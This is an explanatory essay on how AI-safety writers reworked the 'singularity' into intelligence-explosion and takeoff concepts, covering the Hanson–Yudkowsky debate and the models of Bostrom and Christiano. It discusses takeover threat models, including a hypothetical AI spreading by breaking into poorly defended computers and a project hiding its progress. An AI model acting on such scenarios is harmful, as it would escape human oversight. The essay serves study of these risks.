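# From "singularity" to "takeoff": how AI safety reworked the idea of an intelligence explosion

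## How the words changed, 1965 to 2013

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines become so good at designing machines that each generation builds a better successor, until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Over the following decades, it became one of several ideas called the "technological singularity", a phrase that could also mean that technology in general is speeding up, or that nobody can foresee the future beyond some point. From the late 1990s, people thinking about advanced AI, and later about its dangers, began to treat Good's idea separately again. They asked how an AI might improve the abilities it uses to make improvements (recursive self-improvement), and how the world would move from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level (the takeoff).

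### Good's argument

Good's monograph *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is largely about brains, because Good thought that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. The text grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by Good reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than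 not that one would appear in the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building it early.

Good's argument skips some steps between "better machines" and an explosion. If humans built the first machine, it is the best design humans have managed. By definition, the machine is a far better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on itself. But this establishes only that it could build one successor, which might be only slightly better. If each improvement is smaller than the last, the series may level off not far above where it began. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but he did not rule out this possibility or give a figure for how long the process would take.

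### Vinge and the word "singularity"

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea the name by which most people came to know it. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and called that event a singularity because people would have to discard their models of the world once "a new reality rules". Such intelligence could come from a machine like Good's, but large computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

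Vinge quoted Good at length and credited him with "the essence of the runaway", but complained that he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also knew of an older use of "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds. By 1993, the word already covered accelerating technology, an unforeseeable future and a runaway in machine design.

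People noticed the trouble this caused. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have the idea properly examined in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, inviting 34 people, including Good, to comment only on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and an open discussion followed that September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Hanson had presented his own version a few months earlier in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), which was about explosive economic growth. He judged from historical trends that the world might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half.

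### Hard and soft takeoff

The language of takeoff was in use during that discussion. On 16 September 1998, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, without defining either kind of takeoff. Although he called it foolish to give odds, he ranked a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" as most likely, meaning a sudden change that arises across many small connected devices. The second most likely outcome was no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

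Nobody had settled the vocabulary yet. Another contributor to the list wrote in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time". Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used "takeoff" once in passing in an essay that year. In a message of 17 September, he preferred to contrast a "Strong" Singularity with a "Soft" one.

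Seven years later, in a conference talk, Vinge (2005) defined a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, perhaps with room for argument about when it began and ended. He defined a hard takeoff as one that happens in a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and without obvious precursors. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff, but thought a hard one would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake and might defeat any rational planning. He favoured research on amplifying human intelligence partly because it might let researchers keep up as events sped up.

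Vinge's hard takeoff has two conditions, a short duration and a lack of warning. A four-day transition after ten years of plain warning signs would meet the first condition but not the second. The reference entry *Intelligence explosion* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the later discussion took place, drops the second condition and distinguishes hard from soft takeoff by speed alone.

### Three schools

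The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* also came out in 2005, and Vinge listed it among the soft-takeoff scenarios. Its success led a wide public to associate the word "singularity" with curves of accelerating technology. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing distinct ideas into "Singularity paste", and separated them into three schools, each with a core claim and a much stronger one.

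| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
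| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make minds smarter still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and capability surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast of the year 2099 might extend Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it predicts what a smarter mind will bring about. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and no longer follow the old curve. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict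 with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Anyone who expects capability to surge until it meets physical limits is predicting what happens in a period that is unpredictable under the event-horizon claim.

The classification is biased, since Yudkowsky was one of the two advocates listed for the third school. The strong event-horizon claim also goes further than Vinge did in 1998. He said only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before, and he happily speculated about it. Yudkowsky also credited Vinge with coining the word, although Vinge had pointed to von Neumann. Still, the conflict over Moore's Law is real, and it explains why a supporter of the third school would not want to be mistaken for a supporter of the first.

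The strong explosion claim also adds a condition that Good's argument lacked, which is that each improvement must lead to enough further improvement. Suppose that each improvement sets off *k* further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. For any *k* below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky compared this case to a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and called it "FOOM". If *k* stays below 1, recursive self-improvement fizzles out, even though the AI has become better at improving itself.

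Yudkowsky had worked through a version of this in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a reply to the philosopher Max More, who accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would jump from there to superintelligence. *Singularity Analysis* describes an AI that can make its own code more efficient as it becomes more intelligent, which in turn makes it more intelligent. The AI has "bottlenecked" when extra intelligence yields almost no extra efficiency. Yudkowsky granted that a bottleneck might occur exactly at the human level, since all humans seem to have stopped at about the same place, but thought one was more likely to occur earlier, before the AI understood its own architecture. This reasoning doesn't establish when the growth would happen or how long it would take. A chain with *k* at 1.1 grows without limit whether each round takes an hour or ten years, so a fast takeoff needs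 a further premise, which Yudkowsky drew from the speed of transistors in 2007.

### Giving up "singularity"

For a time, "singularity" had named a goal. *The Plan to Singularity*, a tract for people who called themselves Singularitarians, described AI as the best way to bring about the singularity and nanotechnology as the most likely cause of human extinction. By 2012, some people at the Singularity Institute thought the word in its name was harmful.

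*Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a post on LessWrong, asked readers for ideas. A potential supporter had sent the institute's short mission summary to an AI researcher and asked whether the organisation was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity", apparently read no further, and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and the institute's researchers tended to have no view on Moore's Law. The poster's friend in Britain had stopped using the word when discussing AI risk because people there thought the Kurzweil version "a bit mental". The suggested replacements included the Center for AI Safety and the I. J. Good Institute.

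The institute did change its name, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013, but it gave a different reason. It announced that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before. As part of the deal, the institute had agreed to take a new name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. The announcement does not mention Kurzweil's curves. Both explanations could be true, since an organisation that already found its name a burden would give it up easily, but only the agreement with Singularity University is on record as the cause.

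Writers connected with the institute had already gone back to Good's 1965 term, "intelligence explosion", the older of the two labels as applied to machines. Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named Good in the second sentence of *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011). They proposed to ask what assumptions might make such an event plausible and what evidence supports them. But Good started from a machine already far above any human, while Salamon and Bostrom started from AI comparable to humans and had it lead, "fairly rapidly", to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. The definition now included the gap between those two levels and the time it takes to cross it.

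The substitution is easiest to see in a single text. On 23 June 2008 Yudkowsky published a blog post, *Optimization and the Singularity*, about why a self-improving AI would break with earlier patterns of growth. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprints it as a chapter titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" and changes "my Singularity beliefs", near the end, to "my Intelligence Explosion beliefs". The argument leading up to that phrase is almost word for word the same, including a jibe at "sheer Kurzweilian thinking". A later edition, also called *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, omits the closing passage.

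The theory stayed the same under a new label. One author's text in a book from one organisation cannot show that a whole field switched terms, and the field did not switch completely. In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad still criticised a "singularity hypothesis". Thorstad uses "intelligence explosion" for the process and "singularity" for the resulting break in human history.

### Four separate questions

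Once no single word covered everything, it was easier to see that people had been arguing about four things. One is whether the change comes from a general acceleration of technology or from a feedback loop in which machines improve machines. Another is takeoff speed, or how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom later measured this in calendar time, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano measured it in economic growth.

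A takeoff is continuous if capability rises without sudden jumps. Continuity is separate from speed, although Vinge's definition of a hard takeoff combined the two. If an AI's abilities doubled every week along a smooth curve, the takeoff would be both continuous and very fast. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity, "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards", with the snap starting below the human level and quickly passing it.

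The last question is locality, or whether the takeoff happens inside one project or across the economy. Speed does not determine this either. The scenario Vinge thought most likely in 1998 was both very hard and widely distributed. Locality matters a great deal for safety because if one project pulls far ahead, the goals of its AI may be the only ones that count. In November 2008 Hanson listed conditions that keep one competitor from leaving the rest behind, such as leaky information and shared standards, in a post called "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky told him that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a less confusing title.

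## Feedback theory against economic history: the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange

Hanson's list of conditions that hold a front-runner back was part of a debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. The debate began with a few posts in June 2008, resumed in November and ran until mid-December. Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted the exchange with a live debate from 2011 and Hanson's later summaries.

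Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented effects, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson wrote that they disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

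In this debate, Yudkowsky used "FOOM" to mean a scenario in which one AI becomes far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

### The protected meta level

Yudkowsky's argument began with natural selection. A cat is far more complicated than the process of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it, but cats don't improve that process. Yudkowsky called the things being improved the object level, and the process that improves them the meta level. For almost all of life's history, the meta level was "protected", meaning that its products hardly affected how it worked. Sex was a rare exception because it changed how selection worked.

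Yudkowsky argued that each human discovery helps people make others, and that writing and science have taught people to think better, but that they still think with the kind of brain the first farmers had. In his view, an AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit. If it designed a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it could install that algorithm in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

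Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received after *t* years is *y* = *mt*, where *m* is $10, and the graph is a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, the income depends on how much has already built up. The equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *m* is now the interest rate, and *y* grows exponentially. At 10% a year, the owner's wealth doubles about every seven years.

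Yudkowsky also considered stronger feedback, imagining a civilisation of minds running on the computers they design. He modelled this as d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, whose solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity as *t* approaches the constant *C*. He meant this to apply only for as long as Moore's Law would otherwise have held, and he doubted that such equations could describe a real self-improving AI. He meant them to show why past growth is a poor guide once a new feedback loop appears.

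### Fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky then made the stronger claim that a self-improving AI would contain a chain of many linked processes, and that feeding the chain's output back into its start should make the chain "either flatline or blow up". A soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole.

Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that stalled. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up only once. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. He expected that people would have to keep improving an AI until its own improvements were large enough to set off more.

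His main reason for expecting an explosion after that was human evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times as large. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* also did not take ten times as long as the one before it. Yudkowsky concluded that natural selection, which works without insight, had not run into diminishing returns by the time it reached human intelligence. He also thought the large difference in achievement between humans and chimpanzees lightly suggested that general intelligence might have a threshold.

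He also thought that hardware had advanced far beyond AI theory. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, so the first program to use them well for thinking might gain enormous speed at once. By renting more computers or breaking into poorly defended ones, an AI might also spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas brains in the human line took about five million years to grow fivefold.

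In 2011, Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. He argued that language let humans pass on knowledge precisely, and that culture may bring little benefit until it has enough support, after which it accumulates. Humans could therefore have pulled ahead without any great advance in brain design. A reader of the blog raised another objection, that conditions might have favoured intelligence for a while by chance, and only a species that benefited from such luck would be around to study its own evolution. In that case, the fossil record would make brains look easier to improve than they are.

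Readers also criticized Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. One pointed out that *m* in d*y*/d*t* = *my* can have any value. At 5% a year, *y* doubles every fourteen years, and at 25,000% it doubles about once a day. Both curves are exponential, and the equation gives no boundary between soft and hard takeoff. Another reader asked how someone who could not make quantitative predictions could rule out a takeoff of six months.

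Yudkowsky answered the second reader with a comparison to the asteroid Apophis. Predicting its exact path is much harder than estimating the size of the region it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he argued, people would experience only a small part of the range of possible speeds as gradual, so an AI would probably be much slower or much faster.

This makes the keyhole depend on how widely the possible speeds are spread, which the feedback argument doesn't settle. The same reader replied that they might not be spread very widely, since people would do the early work of improving the AI and build its parts. The world economy also reinvests its output, and it has neither fizzled out nor exploded. Yudkowsky could answer that the economy still runs on unimproved human brains, but then his argument would rest on the protected meta level, and the mathematics of feedback would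 add little.

Another objection was that Yudkowsky had ignored negative feedback. People who keep working on the same problem may get logarithmic returns, with each step taking many times more effort than the last. Chipmakers, for example, had needed exponentially growing investment to keep up with Moore's Law. Yudkowsky thought the evidence from evolution nearly ruled out diminishing returns, so he asked for another mechanism. He suggested bureaucracy as one that slows human economies, and asked why an AI wouldn't "just stomp on the mechanism".

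But evolution shows what happens when mutation and selection improve brains up to the human level. Chipmaking seems closer to the case in dispute, because it involves intelligent designers doing research. The evidence from chips was unclear, though. Another reader argued that the number of features on a chip had doubled faster than the investment, which would mean increasing returns. Nobody in the exchange settled this, and economists and AI researchers later tried to measure such returns directly.

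### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson began with the history of economic growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he divided the human past into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate.

| Era | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | Not given | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
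| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

For the first era, Hanson used population as a stand-in for the size of the economy. Each change of era took less time than the previous economy had needed to double. If the next change followed the pattern, growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, and Hanson wrote that the world economy would double every week to a month. His arithmetic is slightly off, since dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, then within three years of the first clear departure from trend the economy would be doubling every year, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

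Hanson treated this extrapolation from two speedups as weak evidence, and told Yudkowsky there was a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. But he also explained why machines might cause the next speedup. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so an innovation that replaced human labour would affect nearly everything. He expected this to come from emulations, computer models of scanned human brains. Companies could copy a trained worker as easily as software, and these workers would get cheaper as computers did. In this account, growth speeds up enormously even if no machine is ever smarter than a person.

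Yudkowsky had already objected to extending Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because the causes of growth would have changed by then. He objected to Hanson's extrapolation for the same reason. He also found it odd to predict the same one-month doubling time whatever the next big innovation was. He could believe in a doubling time of seven years if the innovation was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but one month seemed far too slow to him for a self-improving AI. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, because he did not know which innovation would come next.

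### Untested abstractions

Hanson objected that nobody had tested the idea of a protected meta level, and he tried to test it himself. If changes at the meta level drive growth, he reasoned, the arrival of human culture should have produced a much larger speedup than anything since, and writing and science should have produced the next largest. But the speedups that came with humans, farming and industry were similar in size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

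Yudkowsky replied that he was describing how fast designs improve, which might not show up in population or output. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy and be 20% better at hunting, and there could be fewer wolves as a result. Hanson answered that if the theory could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data. He preferred concepts that economists had spent decades using and correcting.

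The objection is fair, because a theory that doesn't cover past growth is hard to check before the event it predicts. But Hanson's approach also depends on putting self-improving AI in the same category as farming and industry, a choice economists had not tested. Yudkowsky said using one word for all of them "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He also complained of a double standard, since Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers described something no economist had observed.

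### One machine or the whole economy

Hanson had opened the November debate with UberTool, an imaginary company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, because the team's products did too little to improve the team.

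Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky observed that AI projects borrowed little from one another. Two AIs that had each learned about apples would store the knowledge in effectively different languages, and relearning something would often be easier than importing it. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out incompatible and then converge on standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements. He also thought that gains had spread more widely with each transition. Early humans displaced their rivals, but many people who met farmers took up farming themselves, and industrial regions needed one another's trade.

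In "AI Go Foom", Hanson tried to summarize Yudkowsky's argument. A machine can rewrite all of itself, so it can improve faster than a human brain can, and it speeds up as it gets smarter. The system with the faster growth rate eventually wins, wherever it starts. If the advantage is large enough, one computer could go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky answered with his own summary, in which the growth curve is either flat or FOOM. Hanson's version shows more clearly that, in the local scenario, a faster growth rate lets one machine win only if other machines cannot copy its improvements or grow along with it.

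By the closing posts, speed was no longer the main issue. On 10 December, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's scenario needed capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, after which its capability would grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology. The next day he wrote that his argument would still hold if a FOOM took two years. At Hanson's doubling times of a week to a month, the world economy would double between 24 and 104 times in two years.

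Hanson pointed out that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years. They therefore disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and whether anyone would notice in time.

They debated this live in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would control a much larger share of their new world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson gave his win little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such votes.

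Hanson wrote afterwards that the key question was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the design of minds were. If one insight could make an AI much better at finding the next, a single team might pull far ahead of the others. If progress came from many small insights, it probably could not. Faster chips and editable code would not give one team an advantage, because every team would have them. This weakens part of Yudkowsky's case, since fast transistors are a reason to expect fast progress but do not favour any one project. Yudkowsky expected a few large insights to matter most, partly because the human genome is too small to contain a very complicated brain design.

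### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) restates the problem in terms closer to Hanson's. Its central question is how much an AI gains when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, whether through more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. The paper returns to Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction and describes three positions with different values of *k*.

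In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Suppose an effort of *w* yields a return of log(*w*), and the AI adds this return to its effort and tries again. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908 and the second is 6.915, and later returns barely increase. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up at a pace that gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly.

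The paper also distinguishes how much each round of improvement yields from how long the round takes. In the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006. A small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them, so it took two minutes to double. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can improve itself by editing code resembles the faster case, while one that has to wait for a new chip factory resembles the slower one.

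"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" describes the three positions as points on a spectrum and proposes that each side write down its assumed returns, so that historical evidence can rule some of them out. Yudkowsky still defends the explosion in the paper, but he now treats a gradual takeoff as a position to test. This is a better framework than his 2008 "keyhole" argument, which held that a gradual takeoff would require returns to fall within a very narrow range.

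### After deep learning

*Foom & Doom 1*, a later online essay, describes the typical FOOM scenario as involving a small team whose system needed very little computing power. In 2011 Yudkowsky still imagined the first working prototype running on a 2 GHz processor. AI developers have since made much of their progress by training neural networks on far more hardware and data.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that this had surprised him. He could now imagine people scaling a system to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, which he had told Hanson would be the source of fast gains. He also found it more plausible that AI might stay at interesting levels below superintelligence for a while before a FOOM began. He had not abandoned the idea of a FOOM, but he no longer thought rapid progress required one.

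*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective post, reviews the smaller predictions that both men made. Hanson's predictions about hardware held up well. He wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when computers get cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and deep learning took off in much that way. But a commenter on the post suspected that this reading of Hanson was too generous, because his view seemed to imply that deep learning could not work and that each skill would need its own custom engineering.

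Large language models fit parts of both views. In December 2008, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. These models have come much closer to that than he expected, learning many skills through one general method. However, most of their data is text that people wrote, which fits his claim in the same exchange that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

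In 2013 Hanson also wrote that economists' concepts should take priority "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth".

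## Measuring takeoff speed: Bostrom in 2014 and Christiano in 2018

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about speed without agreeing on how to measure it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measured it in calendar time and explained it by how much improvement a given effort produces, much as Yudkowsky had done in 2013. Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (February 2018) used the growth of world output, as Hanson had. The same events can count as fast by one measure and slow by the other.

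### Bostrom's three speeds

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the information sources and technology available in a developed country. He fixed this "human baseline" at its 2014 level so that it wouldn't rise if people became more capable. The takeoff ends when the machine is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined, also measured at its 2014 level.

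| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train new experts, negotiate treaties, try one approach after another |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions and tools they already have |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond what they had prepared in advance |

The boundaries are loose, since Bostrom counted a takeoff of several weeks as fast and one of "many years" as slow in his next chapter. He admitted that nothing in history resembles a fast or moderate takeoff, but still thought a slow one was improbable.

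### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's reasons begin with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative" because nobody has units for any of the three quantities. Progress might speed up because more effort goes in or because the same effort achieves more, and the equation separates these two reasons.

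The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes little. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which it contributes more than the other two combined. From then on, any gain in the system's intelligence also adds substantially to that effort.

The crossover may be a long way off even for a useful tool. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would come close to the crossover only if its products provided most of what its employees need to work.

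### Three growth curves

A worked example shows how much takeoff speed depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the system is past the crossover and supplies all the optimization power, which equals 0.1*I* per year, where *I* is its intelligence. Let *I* and recalcitrance both start at 1. These numbers are illustrative.

If recalcitrance stays at 1, then d*I*/d*t* = 0.1*I* and *I* = e^(0.1*t*). Intelligence doubles about every seven years, like the wealth of Yudkowsky's bond owner.

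If recalcitrance rises as the square root of *I*, then d*I*/d*t* = 0.1√*I*, and *I* = (1 + 0.05*t*)². Intelligence still grows without limit, but the first doubling takes about 8 years and the second about 12.

If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = 0.1*I*², and *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*). The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. The formula goes to infinity at year 10.

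| Recalcitrance | *I* at year 5 | *I* at year 10 | *I* at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Rises as √*I* | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Falls as 1/*I* | 2 | Infinite | No value |

Bostrom's own example uses falling recalcitrance. He supposed that people put in a constant effort before the crossover and that the system's capability doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's Law plus advances in software. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capability (1/*I*). From the crossover, when the system's own effort matches the effort from outside, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the formula gives infinite capability after 18 months.

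The result depends on assuming that effort was constant. If effort had also been doubling every 18 months, the same record of progress would imply constant recalcitrance, and the blow-up would disappear. Yudkowsky's readers had made the same point about chipmaking in 2008.

Nobody expects literal infinity, and Bostrom noted that the system would run into physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, adds that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time an AI takes to build a better AI shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Suppose that in the third case the gains took effect just once a year. Intelligence would then stay finite, but it would still rise from about 6 at year 10 to about 16,000 at year 15.

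### Is recalcitrance low?

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might drop around the human baseline. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. If it ran on a PC, its developers could give it thousands of times more hardware for a million dollars. If one missing insight had been holding AI back, finding it might carry a system from below human level to far above it. Bostrom acknowledged that the first human-level AI might already need supercomputers, which a project could not multiply cheaply, and he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

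Grace thought the case for a fast takeoff was weak. The gains from reading and from buying hardware are one-off, and she expected developers to use them up before AI reached human level. She asked why an AI that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet. In the constant-recalcitrance case above, a one-off tenfold gain would save 23 years, but intelligence would still double only every seven years afterwards.

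Her objection about reading has held up well. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text from the start, so they did not leave a large body of text unread until a system reached human level. Part of the hardware argument still holds, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise as money and researchers poured into a project that looked promising. Grace agreed that effort would rise, but said this happens with many technologies without one project coming to rival the rest of the world. She also checked whether extra funding speeds up progress in renewable energy, a case she picked before seeing the data. Government funding had jumped around 1980, but the measures of progress she found showed surprisingly little response. A single technology is weak evidence, but it bears on a step in Bostrom's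 argument for which he gave no numbers.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, criticized the model on other grounds. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the growth in optimization power. With the numbers used above, *I* would increase by 0.1 every year and reach only 3 after twenty years. Bostrom did mention rising recalcitrance, although Benthall wrote that he never does. Bostrom described easy improvements running out, and said a fast takeoff was possible even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided optimization power grew fast enough. But when optimization power is only proportional to intelligence, any rise in recalcitrance makes the next doubling slower than the last. The takeoff could then be fast only if the doublings were very short to begin with.

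Benthall also argued that recalcitrance is high for prediction, an ability that any intelligent system needs. A system that learns by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve its predictions by computing the updates more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. The updates cannot be more accurate than perfect or faster than the hardware allows. The system can only choose better starting assumptions intelligently by learning from data, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall concluded that an AI would not get very far by rewriting its own code.

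This is a good reason to pay attention to data and hardware but a weaker reason to dismiss an explosion, because a limit slows a system only when the system gets near it. Benthall did not estimate how far a human-level AI would be from perfect accuracy or from the fastest possible use of its hardware.

### Christiano's test

Christiano's definition avoids having to measure intelligence by using world output instead. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100%. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. In a fast takeoff, growth might go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at around 30%.

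The following invented timeline is slow by Christiano's test.

| Year | World output | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | AI is below Bostrom's human baseline but already useful |
| 2 | 141 | AI reaches the human baseline |
| 4 | 200 | The four-year doubling is complete |
| 5 | 400 | The one-year doubling is complete, and AI reaches strong superintelligence |

Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate because it lasts three years by his measure, from year 2 to year 5. If AI had reached the human baseline only three days before strong superintelligence, he would have called it fast. Christiano's verdict would not have changed, as long as weaker AI had produced the same growth.

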